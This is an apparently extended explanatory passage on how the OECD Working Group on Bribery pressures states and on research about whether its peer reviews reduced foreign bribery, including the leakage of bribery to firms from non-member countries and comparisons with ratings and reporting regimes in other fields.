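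The group follows up on each report after adopting it. When it adopted Belgium's Phase 4 report in March 2025, it asked Belgium to report back in March 2027 on every recommendation and on its bribery cases. Delegates also give updates on their countries' cases at the regular meetings, where other delegates can ask why nobody has investigated a particular allegation, even when the country is not under review.

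### When a state does not act

The OECD lists seven additional measures in slides on the Working Group. Its *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the March 2025 meeting gives examples of most of them.

| Measure | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reports | The state reports sooner or more often | Germany, on corporate liability, due June 2025 |
| Letter from the chair | The chair writes to ministers | Norway and Spain, agreed in March 2025 |
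| Technical mission | Experts hold talks in the country | Slovenia, February 2025 |
| High-level mission | A delegation meets ministers and senior officials | Peru, January 2025 |
| Monitoring sub-group | A few members follow the state's progress closely | Hungary |
| Public statement | The group publishes its concerns | States that had left key recommendations undone in 2021 |
| Due diligence warning | The group advises investors to take extra care with the country's companies | Threatened against the United Kingdom |

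The group can also repeat a review or hold a state back from the next phase. In 2021 it suspended Russia's Phase 3 review because Russia had made too little progress on earlier recommendations.

None of these measures directly takes money or market access away from a state. The convention has no hard sanctions, although Global Anticorruption Blog's *The OECD Rightly Rejects Claims that U.S. FCPA Enforcement Is Improperly Politicized* (2020) mentions expulsion as a possibility in extreme cases. The due diligence warning comes closest to a penalty because the country's companies could lose business.

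Even so, the group notices missing reports much more quickly than the WTO's subsidies committee does. Denmark was late with its one-year and two-year follow-up reports. In March 2025 the group recorded its regret, Denmark apologised, and the group decided to invite the Danish ambassador to its next meeting. No WTO member has had to explain a missing subsidy notification in this way. The Working Group has far fewer members to track, though, and each owes it only a few reports, on dates fixed for that country.

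### What the delegates told Jongen

In 2015 Jongen sent an online survey to 192 people, nearly everyone who had taken part in the Working Group since the start of 2014. Seventy-four people (38.5 percent) answered, 66 of them state delegates and 8 OECD staff. Jongen also interviewed 15 delegates and two staff members between 2014 and 2020.

| Item | Share agreeing, or answering "to a large extent" or "completely" | Answers |
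|---|---|---|
| Without the group, it would be hard to learn what other members do about bribery | 84% | 69 |
| The group exerts peer pressure | 76% | 71 |
| The group exerts public pressure | 51% | 70 |
| I feel under pressure to implement its recommendations | 90% | 61 |
| The group gives an accurate overview of a state's performance | 72% | 72 |
| The group promotes mutual learning | just under 70% | 72 |

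Ninety-seven percent of respondents thought peer review was an appropriate way to assess states, but respondents were much less sure that the group could provide technical help.

The interviews help explain why the pressure delegates feel does not always change policy. Delegates who sit through a hostile meeting in Paris go home to colleagues who were not there. One delegate said the justice ministry cooperated because its own people had to attend, while the finance ministry kept its distance and the accountants' association barely knew the review existed. Another said hardly anyone took notice when they informed the government of a negative report.

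Delegates fear repeat reviews more than criticism, because a repeat takes up the time of officials in several ministries for months. Some governments made at least minimal changes when the group only threatened a repeat review. This fits the view that governments weigh burdens, although the burden here is mostly administrative.

Jongen's interviewees all found the convention's obligations clear, which gives less support to the idea that states fall short because the rules are unclear. Many complained of too few investigators and too little money, but several added that their governments had made foreign bribery a lower priority. A government that wants more prosecutors for these cases can usually find some. Jongen therefore concludes that transparency, pressure and learning can all help, but that none achieves much without political will. At the time, 21 of the 44 parties had never concluded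 a foreign bribery case.

These percentages are uncertain because more than 60 percent of the people Jongen contacted did not reply. Of the 71 who answered the question about peer pressure, 54 thought the group exerted a lot of it. The true share among all 192 could range from 28 percent, if everyone else disagreed, to 91 percent, if everyone else agreed. Neither extreme is likely, and the respondents resembled the whole group in regional background. But people who value the meetings may be more willing to fill in a survey about them, and the eight staff members were judging their own work.

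Participants know whether they felt embarrassed, whether they learned how a colleague had built a case, and which ministry ignored the report. They are poorly placed to judge whether their government would have passed a law without the review, and Jongen makes no causal claims. The survey also left out ministers, who decide budgets, and the companies that might pay bribes. Finding out whether those companies paid fewer bribes would require different data.

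### How many recommendations governments carry out

The follow-up reports show how many recommendations countries have implemented, without relying on opinion surveys. In 2020 the Working Group made nine recommendations to the United States. The OECD (2022) recorded that the United States had fully implemented five, partially implemented three and not implemented one. Chile did far worse. In March 2023 the group found a lack of progress on all but one of 18 outstanding recommendations to Chile, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023).

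The two results are less comparable than they look, because the 18 were those still outstanding after Chile's earlier follow-up. If a state receives 20 recommendations, carries out 12 in the first two years and one more in the next two, its second report would record progress on one out of eight, although it has carried out 13 out of 20 overall. Governments also usually complete the easy recommendations first, such as new guidance for embassies, while a law on corporate liability may take years to get through parliament.

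The Working Group does the counting, so the reviewed state cannot simply give itself a good mark. But the group relies heavily on that state's written report. It based its 2022 conclusions about the United States on what the United States had submitted.

The OECD's reviews of economic and environmental policy are softer, because governments have made few binding promises about, say, how to tax property, and so usually break no commitment when they reject the OECD's advice. The OECD's economic surveys list its past recommendations and what the government has since done about them. The OECD therefore judges how far governments have followed its own advice, and it must decide how to treat reforms that are half finished or that ministers had planned before its economists recommended them. Governments may follow much of the advice because the reviewers were persuasive, or because they recommended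 what the finance ministry already wanted. The same doubt applies less strongly to the Working Group, because its recommendations follow from a treaty and states often resist them for years.

Officials don't necessarily consider a stricter review more authoritative. In an earlier article, *The authority of peer reviews among states*, Jongen used a survey and 45 interviews to compare the Working Group with two other anti-corruption reviews, those of the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) and the UN Convention against Corruption. GRECO publishes a full report only if the reviewed state agrees, yet participants considered it more authoritative than the Working Group. Jongen attributes such differences to who the members are, how the review works and which officials take part. Diplomats play a bigger role in the UN review, while the other two consist mostly of anti-corruption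 specialists.

### Two governments that changed their laws

In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems. The government argued that continuing would harm national security by damaging cooperation with the Saudis. Under Article 5 of the convention, a prosecution must not depend on its possible effect on relations with another state. The Working Group expressed concern within weeks and then ordered a repeat review. In October 2008 it published a report sharply criticising Britain for failing to modernise its bribery laws, and it threatened to blacklist British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010.

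Jongen credits the threat with bringing about this overhaul, and the order of events supports that. But the scandal had also made bribery a subject of domestic politics, so the Working Group was not the only source of pressure. The Working Group also got only part of what it wanted, since Britain adopted one of the strictest bribery laws in the world but the Serious Fraud Office did not reopen the Saudi investigation.

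Argentina had no law that let it punish companies for foreign bribery. The Working Group found it in serious breach of the convention in 2014 and reviewed it again in March 2017. Argentina's congress passed a corporate liability law that November, and the group then repeated its Phase 1 review to check the new text. Argentina had asked to join the OECD in 2016, and every member must belong to the convention. Its government therefore stood to gain from a good report, an incentive that criticism alone could not have created.

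Germany began prosecuting more foreign bribery after the scandal over bribes paid by the engineering company Siemens. One delegate told Jongen that reformers could only hope for a large scandal, after which governments would move fast. Earlier reviews help at that point because they have already listed the gaps in the law for ministers who suddenly want reform. On this view, reviews have more effect on what a government does once it decides to act than on whether it decides to act.

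### The United States changes course

For most of the convention's history, the United States pressed the other parties. It had banned foreign bribery in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and lobbied for the treaty so that its companies' competitors would face the same rules. The OECD (2010) counted 88 enterprises that the United States had held accountable for foreign bribery since 2002. OECD's *With its strong enforcement record the United States confirms its leading role* (2020) adds 174 companies between September 2010 and July 2019, for a total of 262. All the parties combined had sanctioned 695 entities by the end of 2020, so if the counts use similar definitions, the United States accounted for more than a third of them.

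Experts from the United Kingdom and Argentina led the 2020 review of the United States. They examined, among other things, the charge that national political or economic interests improperly influenced American prosecutions, and the Working Group rejected it.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that paused most enforcement of the act for 180 days. Weiss (2025), in *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*, reported that Trump justified the pause by saying the act harmed American competitiveness. According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update*, Trump had already called the act a "horrible law" in a television interview in 2012.

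Transparency International (2025) wrote to the Working Group nine days after the order to ask it to address the pause. Two former chairs of the group, Drago Kos and Mark Pieth, wrote to the US attorney general with the former OECD official Nicola Bonucci and others. According to the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*, they argued that weaker enforcement would not make American companies more competitive and that foreign officials would be more likely to ask them for bribes.

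At the Working Group's meeting from 11 to 14 March, the United States gave an oral update on the order, and other parties expressed concern about what it meant for the convention. The group invited the United States to report back in June. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) cites media reports that some of the concerns were about whether the order breached American obligations. At the same meeting, the group agreed to write to the Norwegian justice minister about slow reforms and judged a Polish action plan insufficient.

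The United States therefore got a milder response than Norway, although it had changed its policy much more. This is partly because the order was a month old, while Norway had been through several rounds of follow-up, and the group usually increases pressure over several meetings. It is less clear whether the group would have been as patient with a small country that had suspended its bribery law by decree.

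In June 2025, two months before the 180 days were up, the Justice Department issued new guidelines that in effect ended the pause. The United States was due to report back that same month, but the order had set its own time limit, so the timing is weak evidence that the Working Group had any influence.

The content of the guidelines, however, is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, under which investigation and prosecution "shall not be influenced by consideration of national economic interest". HSF Kramer (2025) explains that prosecutors must now consider whether the foreign official's misconduct harmed American companies and whether a case would advance national security, which the guidelines tie to American companies "gaining strategic business advantages" in fields such as critical minerals and ports. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments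 for June 2025* (2025) compares the two texts and describes the guidelines as a significant departure from earlier practice. Because the convention specifically excludes national economic interest, it is difficult to defend the guidelines as merely setting priorities, as every prosecutor must.

Enforcement has since resumed on a smaller scale. By 18 July 2025 neither the Justice Department nor the Securities and Exchange Commission had announced a new case that year, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2025). The department then closed an investigation of the insurer Liberty Mutual without charges, and in November 2025 a subsidiary of the telecommunications company Millicom entered a deferred prosecution agreement, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025). Old cases have also continued, including that of a former aircraft maintenance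 sales manager who was publicly charged in 2013 and has pleaded guilty, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

In November 2026 the Justice Department brought its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). That law punishes foreign officials who demand bribes. It fits the new guidelines' focus on officials who harm American companies, but it does little for American compliance with the convention, which covers the people who pay bribes.

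Peer review could reveal very little, because Trump had announced the policy in public and given reasons for it. In the simple model of reporting duties, exposure was already certain, so whether the United States complies depends only on what it loses when others object. The Working Group's strongest measure is a warning to investors about a country's companies. Using it against the group's largest economy would be drastic, and other members might hesitate to support it.

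The review calendar is also slow. The United States had its Phase 4 review in 2020 and its follow-up in 2022, and Phase 4 is still the latest phase. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026) contains its most recent enforcement figures, which run to 2024, before the pause. It described progress as uneven and called on governments to speed up enforcement. In mid-2026 the OECD still listed the United States as an ordinary party and noted a restriction only for Russia, whose participation it had limited after the invasion of Ukraine. The Working Group next meets from 8 to 11 December 2026.

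The United States has left GRECO, which participants had rated as more authoritative than the Working Group. It gave notice on 28 September 2026, after 26 years of membership, and only Russia and Belarus had left before it, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The United States remains in the Working Group, where leaving would have more serious consequences, because withdrawing from the convention would call its OECD membership into question.

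## Whether foreign bribery fell after OECD peer reviews

Since 2018 a small group of researchers has studied whether the OECD's reviews reduced companies' bribery abroad. They conclude that firms from reviewed countries cut back on bribery abroad, while some competitors from countries outside the system bribed more. The evidence is fairly good for Vietnam and weaker elsewhere.

### Counting what people hide

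Both parties to a bribe want to keep it secret, so court cases capture only the bribes that somebody found. The number of cases therefore depends on investigators' work as much as on companies' conduct. If German prosecutors double their efforts, Germany's count goes up, and the country looks more corrupt because it is doing more against bribery. Surveys can understate bribery when enforcement increases, because managers have more reason to deny paying once their home country starts prosecuting. A survey could then show a fall in bribery when managers had only become less honest in their answers.

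Bribery also rises and falls for reasons that have nothing to do with the OECD. To allow for this, researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a group not exposed:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of firms from countries in the convention bribed before a review and 20 percent did afterwards. Among firms from other countries, the share fell from 30 to 27 percent over the same period because the host government had simplified its permits. The estimated effect of the review is a drop of 7 percentage points, which is the 10-point drop among firms from convention countries minus the 3 points due to simpler permits.

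This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and if the policy does not affect the unexposed group. The second condition fails when outsiders bribe more because their rivals have stopped (leakage). If the share of firms that bribe falls from 30 to 20 percent among convention firms and rises from 30 to 40 percent among outsiders, the formula gives −20 percentage points. That is twice the actual fall among convention firms, and if the groups are equal in size, as many firms bribe as before.

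### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Vietnam is outside the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention but attracts investors from countries inside and outside it, so both groups deal with the same officials. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Jensen and Malesky measured these investors' bribery with a list experiment, a survey technique that protects the person answering.

Researchers randomly divide the respondents into two groups. The first group reads a list of harmless business activities and says only how many the firm has done. The second group reads the same list with paying a bribe added. Respondents don't reveal which items they counted, but the difference between the two averages shows how common bribery is. If the first group averages 2.0 items and the second 2.2, about 20 percent of firms paid a bribe.

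Jensen and Malesky found that after the Phase 3 reviews began in 2010, firms in Vietnam from convention countries reduced their bribery relative to firms from other countries. *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary from the Duke University research centre DCID, reports that bribery by the other firms rose enough to offset the reduction. So the firms the convention covers seem to have complied, but Vietnamese officials may have collected about as many bribes as before.

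List experiments are imprecise. With 400 firms reading each list, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the estimated share has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A difference-in-differences needs four such shares, which doubles the margin to 28 points. Pooling several years of surveys narrows the margin, and the Vietnamese survey reaches more than 1,500 foreign investors a year. Even so, only large changes would show up clearly. The study also covers only one country, where convention firms and outsiders compete heavily and leakage should therefore be worst.

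### Why one firm's restraint helps its rivals

*"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a model to explain the rise in bribery among outsiders. Firms decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each firm's profit shrinks as more enter. A firm can try to enter honestly or pay a bribe, which costs extra but guarantees access. A treaty raises the expected cost of bribing for only some firms.

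A simplified example with invented numbers shows the result. Firms must each pay a bribe of 30 to share a protected market worth 100. Three firms pay, because each gets 33, but a fourth would get only 25 and stays out. Two of the three are from convention countries. The convention then adds an expected penalty of 15, which raises the cost of a bribe for those two firms to 45, more than the 33 they get, so they leave. If two firms from non-convention countries are waiting to enter, they replace them and officials still collect three bribes, but if only one is waiting, officials collect two.

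Leakage therefore depends on how many outsiders are ready to replace those who comply. It also gets worse as the treaty becomes more effective, because greater compliance leaves a larger gap for outsiders to fill. The same would apply to rules that bind only some of the world's AI developers.

Chapman and colleagues had no direct data on competition or on bribes worldwide, so they tested other predictions of the model on Vietnamese surveys from 2010 to 2017. More productive firms bribed less, as expected if weaker firms use bribes to enter markets where they could not otherwise survive. After Phase 3 began, a smaller share of new foreign firms and capital came from countries that enforced the convention, and a larger share came from countries outside the convention and members that enforced it poorly. Firms from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to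 local Vietnamese businesses.

Part of the fall in Vietnam could reflect subcontracting, because a manager who hires a local agent and asks no questions may honestly leave the agent's bribe out of the count. However, Crippa found in work on foreign investment that common anti-bribery rules change competition in ways that do not necessarily harm the firms they cover. If those firms keep most of their business, firms outside the rules have less to take over than the model suggests.

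### Recorded cases around the world

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, extended the question to 195 countries, using 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They dropped the 787 cases that first emerged in the firm's home country so that the measure would not depend on how actively home countries prosecute. Of the remaining 658 cases, 307 emerged in the country of the bribed official, 231 in the United States as a third country and 120 in other third countries.

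Each case links one firm's home country to one official's country. For example, the joint venture behind a gas plant on Bonny Island in Nigeria counts as four cases because its four companies came from four countries. A bribe paid by a foreign subsidiary counts towards the parent company's country.

A country counts as reviewed from the year it entered Phase 3. Thirty-seven countries had entered it by 2014 and 40 by 2019. Crippa and colleagues compared reviewed countries with countries outside the convention and with members still waiting for the review. They used the usual method and six newer ones designed for policies that start at different times in different places.

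Before the reviews, the difference in recorded bribery between firms from reviewed countries and firms from other countries showed no significant trend. Afterwards, recorded bribery by firms from reviewed countries fell relative to the others. The fall was significant in the second year and consistently so after the fourth, apart from the eighth year, which has few observations. By the sixth year, the relative fall was about one case per country per year. Reviewed countries had averaged 0.74 cases a year before the reviews, so Crippa and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 135 percent.

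They repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the date of Phase 2 in place of Phase 3 | No effect |
| Count only cases that authorities later dropped | No effect |
| Leave out cases that emerged in the bribed official's country | Fall starts immediately |
| Leave out cases that emerged in the United States as a third country | Fall from the fourth year |
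| Compare only countries that eventually entered Phase 3 | Similar fall, from 800 observations |
| Treat every country as reviewed from 2010 | Fall from about 2016 |

The first two rows are the most reassuring, because a general decline in bribery by rich countries' firms might well have shown up after Phase 2 too, and a change in how often people make accusations should have affected the dropped cases.

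The size of the fall is harder to believe. No country's firms can cut bribery by more than 100 percent, so either the year before the review was worse than average or bribery rose elsewhere. A rise elsewhere cannot explain much. The 155 countries that never entered Phase 3 would have needed about 39 more cases a year between them to account for the extra quarter of a case, and the dataset averages only 33 a year worldwide. If the estimate is taken literally, recorded bribery by firms from reviewed countries nearly disappeared within about six years, unless it had been unusually high just before the reviews.

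Slow discovery may account for part of this. Bribes are often discovered years later, and some of those from the late 2010s may not have been found by May 2025, when the researchers last updated their data. A general drop in discovery removes more cases from countries that have many. If investigators everywhere found half as many, a country with 0.74 cases would fall to 0.37 and one with 0.02 to 0.01. The formula would then show a fall of 0.36, the difference between the two drops, even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

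Comparing only countries that eventually entered Phase 3 should guard against this, since they resemble one another more closely. But after 2014 only three of them had yet to enter it, so the estimates for later years depend on a handful of countries. Crippa and colleagues warn readers not to interpret those estimates closely.

Excluding cases that emerged at home could also exaggerate the fall. If reviews push home prosecutors to find bribes sooner, some cases that foreign investigators would have uncovered first drop out of the count. The effect is probably modest. Suppose firms pay 100 bribes, home prosecutors catch 10 first, and foreign investigators find a fifth of the remaining 90, or 18. If home prosecutors double their catch to 20, foreign investigators find 16, a fall of 11 percent. Home prosecutors would have to catch vastly more bribes to produce the whole result this way.

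### Did outsiders fill the gap?

A falling gap between the two groups could come from less bribery by reviewed countries' firms, more by everyone else's, or both. To separate these, Crippa and colleagues reasoned that outsiders gain from their rivals' restraint only where they actually compete. They measured the competition that firms from country i face from country j in market z as

similarity of i's and j's exports × j's share of z's imports

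and added this up over every country j that had not entered Phase 3. In the Philippines, for instance, an Italian exporter faces more competition from China than from Germany, because China supplies more of what the Philippines buys. The measure uses trade in goods, so it can miss rivalry for construction contracts, such as the one for the gas plant in Nigeria.

They then sorted pairs of home country and host country into thirds by the amount of competition, controlling for the size of both economies and the trade between them. The third column below is their inference, which assumes that reviewed countries' firms cut bribery by the same amount everywhere, so any larger change in the gap must come from outsiders bribing more. The last column compares the change with the reviewed countries' earlier average of 0.74 cases spread over 194 possible host countries, or about 0.0038 per pair.

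| Competition from unreviewed countries | Change in the gap, cases per pair per year | Leakage inferred | Change as a share of reviewed countries' earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.0007 | none | 18% |
| Middle third | −0.001 | 0.0003 | 26% |
| Highest third | −0.002 | 0.0013 | 52% |

The fall in the lowest third is less than a fifth of the reviewed countries' own average. Crippa and colleagues report it as about 100 percent because they compare it with the average across all unreviewed pairs (0.0007 cases), and most of those pairs involve countries whose firms hardly appear in the data. They also conclude that in the highest third, outsiders added nearly twice as many cases as reviewed countries' firms gave up (0.0013 against 0.0007).

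This also undermines the inference about leakage. The largest change, 0.002, is only about half the previous average for reviewed countries' firms. Those firms could have produced all of it themselves if they had more bribery to give up in competitive markets. For example, if they had averaged 0.0007 cases in less competitive markets and 0.002 in competitive ones, then stopped completely in both, the table would show the same changes even if outsiders paid no extra bribes.

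The leakage is also large for a dataset with so few cases. The 195 countries form 37,830 pairs. A third of these is about 12,600, and the countries that never entered Phase 3 would account for roughly 10,000 of them if they were spread evenly. An extra 0.0013 cases per pair makes 13 cases a year, compared with 33 recorded a year worldwide. Yet an appendix list for 2010 to 2019, whose totals do not match the main table, shows only 12 cases for China, the most for any country outside the convention.

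The appendix contains two more weak points. When Crippa and colleagues leave out cases that emerged in the United States, the coefficient linking the effect of Phase 3 to competition shrinks from −0.010 (standard error 0.005) to −0.002 (0.004), which is indistinguishable from zero. The apparent leakage therefore depends on which cases American investigators found. When they split countries at the median level of competition and repeat the year-by-year analysis, they find no significant effect in the less competitive countries, where their theory predicts only a fall in bribery.

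None of this rules out leakage. The better evidence for it comes from Vietnam, where researchers directly surveyed firms from countries outside the convention and found that they bribed more. How far this happened elsewhere is unclear, and a worldwide estimate would need better records of bribery by firms from China, India and other large exporters outside the convention.

### Reviewers, prosecutors and American law

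Even if bribery fell after Phase 3, the reviews may not be the only cause. By Crippa and colleagues' count, members of the convention enforced 259 cases from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014. In the five years before and after each country's own Phase 3 review, the number rose from 355 to 674. They take this as evidence that Phase 3 raised the risk of punishment. But these figures have no comparison group, and because most reviews took place between 2010 and 2014, both comparisons mainly contrast the late 2000s with the early 2010s, and other things changed in those years. For example, the Working Group had repeated an earlier review of Britain before Phase 3 existed, and Britain then passed its Bribery Act in 2010.

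Prosecution looks more important to companies than peer review. Phase 2 reviews, which also include a visit, had no measurable effect. In Vietnam, firms from members that enforced the convention poorly gained ground alongside firms from countries outside it, even though the Working Group reviews all members under the same rules. If companies were reacting to the reports, firms from the poor enforcers should have become cautious too. Reviews would therefore reduce bribery mainly where they persuade governments to prosecute, which many have resisted for years.

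Fear of American law could have had a similar effect. The United States interprets its jurisdiction broadly and often punishes foreign companies, so a German or Brazilian manager had reason to be careful whatever the Working Group wrote. The worldwide fall survives when Crippa and colleagues leave out cases that emerged in the United States, but this doesn't rule out the effect of that fear on managers elsewhere. The timing is more helpful, because there is no reason for fear of American prosecutors to jump in the year of a country's own review. However, so many reviews took place within five years that the dates do not separate the two explanations very well.

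American cases might also have worked indirectly by shaming other governments into prosecuting their own companies. Acorn and Allen tested this in *Transnational Legal Spillover* and found little support for it. Once they accounted for how much a country exports to very corrupt markets, an American case against one of its companies no longer predicted that the country would start prosecuting. Countries whose companies do more business in corrupt places were more likely to enforce.

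### Few members prosecute

The size of the worldwide fall is also puzzling because so few members have punished anyone. The OECD's *2017 Enforcement of the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2018) lists criminal sanctions by country from 1999 through 2017.

| Country | Share of world exports | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.9% | 316 | 11 |
| United States | 9.5% | 99 | 125 |
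| Hungary | 0.6% | 26 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1.2% | 25 | 0 |
| France | 3.7% | 15 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3.5% | 14 | 7 |
| Japan | 4.2% | 10 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 3.2% | 0 | 7 |
| Mexico | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Ireland | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |

Germany and the United States sanctioned 415 of the 560 individuals and 136 of the 184 companies, about three quarters of each total. The German figure includes some related offences, so it is not strictly comparable. A country with no sanctions may still have prosecuted cases. Finland had sanctioned nobody, but its courts had acquitted 18 people and 4 companies.

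According to the OECD, 16 of the 46 members had never sanctioned anyone for foreign bribery by the end of 2024, down from 21 seven years earlier. In total, members had sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, and had imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But the number of individuals sanctioned fell from roughly 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024.

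Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) compared each country's enforcement with its share of world exports and rated only Switzerland and the United States, which together made up 11.8 percent of exports, as active enforcers. If companies avoid bribery only when they expect prosecution at home, firms in most member countries had little reason to avoid it. Either the fall in bribery was concentrated in a few countries, or something else restrained firms in the rest, and American law is the obvious candidate.

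The American retreat from enforcing foreign bribery law since 2025 will help to show whether OECD reviews or fear of American prosecution does more to deter bribery. The Justice Department reached only two corporate resolutions and brought one corporate indictment in 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause in enforcement, staff cuts and reversals of sanctions have weakened American enforcement and global leadership. If fear of American prosecution was the main deterrent, bribery by European and Asian firms should rise even though the OECD reviews continue. If the reviews or home prosecutors matter more, the behavior of American firms should change most. Because bribes take years to surface, researchers may not be able to tell before the 2030s.

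Fewer countries are staying outside the convention. Ukraine completed the legal steps to join in early December 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*), and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand applied in 2025. China, a much bigger competitor than any of them, has not joined, but it has drafted a law that would punish Chinese companies for bribing foreign officials (Compliance Week, 2026, *China’s draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law adds compliance burden on foreign companies*). If China passes and enforces the law, its firms would face some of the same risk at home without any OECD review.

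## Studies of public ratings, blacklists and treaty reports

OECD bribery reviews combine a written report, published criticism, return visits and a threat to the country's companies. Any of these could change what a government does, and bribery data can't show which of them matters. Other international regimes use only some of these features, so comparing regimes gives a rough idea of what each feature adds.

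| Regime | Who judges the state | What the public sees | What a bad result can lead to | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Torture | A committee of independent experts | The state's report and the committee's comments | Criticism | Every four years, in principle |
| US Trafficking in Persons Report | The US State Department | One of four grades | Criticism and, rarely, loss of US aid | Every year |
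| Financial Action Task Force | Experts from other governments and international bodies | A list of states that fall short | Banks may delay or avoid business with the country | About every ten years, with closer monitoring of listed states |
| Joint External Evaluation for epidemics | The state itself, then an outside team | Scores | Criticism | At the state's request |

Each regime also deals with a different problem, so their results may differ because of the subject as much as the design.

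### Reports without grades

Parties to the Convention against Torture must report on their own conduct. The Committee against Torture questions each government about its report and publishes conclusions, but it gives no grade and cannot punish anyone.

Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, collected data on the reports that states had submitted and tested whether torture and inhumane treatment became less widespread. They conclude that the process helped, and they attribute this to people inside the country, who learn from the review what their government has done and can press it to do better. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020), they write that this finding calls into question earlier claims that self-reporting is inconsequential.

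The main weakness is that states partly choose whether to report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that a government's decision to submit a report depends heavily on its commitment to human rights, its institutional capacity and what neighbouring countries do. A government that wants to end torture may both file its reports and train its police better, so part of the improvement could have happened without the reports.

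Closer scrutiny uncovers more torture, just as it uncovers more bribery. This would hide an improvement, so it gives no reason to doubt the study's conclusion.

Experts read the reports and question the government about them, so the result doesn't show that self-reporting works by itself. WTO subsidy notifications receive much less scrutiny, and few people outside trade ministries have a reason to read them.

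### Foreign criticism and public opinion

Published criticism can matter at home only if voters care about it. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this in four survey experiments with American adults, three in autumn 2018 and one in January 2021. Respondents read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris climate agreement and promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. They were randomly assigned to versions that differed in how far the government cut emissions and whether many countries said that the United States should be ashamed of itself, so there is no selection effect in who read the criticism.

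The first experiment, with 2,884 respondents, gave these approval rates:

| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 percent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 percent, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism lowered approval by 22 points when the government had kept part of its promise. It made almost no difference when the government had done nothing, because approval was already low.

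Criticism from other countries also changes how much approval a government gains at each step. Without criticism, the first small cut raises approval by 47 points and keeping the whole promise adds only 9. If other countries criticise only governments that fall short, the first cut raises approval by 26 points and keeping the whole promise adds another 31. Tingley and Tomz emphasise the second step, where the incentive is about three times as strong as it is without criticism. But a government that cannot manage the full cut would also gain less approval for starting.

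A government can limit the damage by apologising. When respondents read that the United States had admitted fault and promised to do more, the loss fell from 22 points to 8. When they read that it had told other countries not to meddle, the loss fell only to 16. The experiment doesn't show how long an apology would work if the government then did nothing. It made little difference whether the critics were allies. Democrats reacted more strongly than Republicans.

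The main limitation is that the researchers told every respondent in the criticism group what foreigners had said. Few voters hear about real reviews, and Edwards found hardly any references to China's trade policy reviews in the American media. The surveys also measured approval of a hypothetical policy in one country. In another survey experiment, on joining a hypothetical treaty to ban explosive weapons, praise from other countries increased support but shaming did not.

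In a survey of more than 800 climate diplomats and scientific experts, 77 percent agreed with using naming and shaming, and 57 percent expected it to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act*. Like the OECD delegates in Jongen's survey, these respondents know the process well but may overrate its effect.

### What a grade adds

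The US State Department has rated governments' efforts against human trafficking since 2001. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) examined how quickly countries made all forms of trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011. Their main statistical models cover 160 countries, 107 of which passed such a law. The models estimate that, in a given year, a country without the law was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass one if it was in the report. For example, if 5 in 100 countries outside the report passed a law in a given year, about 17 in 100 similar countries in the report would. The true ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven.

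| Rating in the previous year | Likelihood of passing a law, compared with an unrated country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

Countries on the watch list were about 2.6 times as likely to pass a law as those in Tier 2. This is the study's best evidence for the effect of grading, because the State Department published a report on both groups and they differed mainly in that the watch-list countries had fallen below an acceptable standard. The figure for Tier 2 is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, so publication without a bad grade may have had little effect.

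The figure for Tier 1 is harder to explain. Kelley and Simmons suggest that well-rated governments wanted to keep their status, but these governments may already have cared more about trafficking. If so, this selection effect could have inflated the other figures too.

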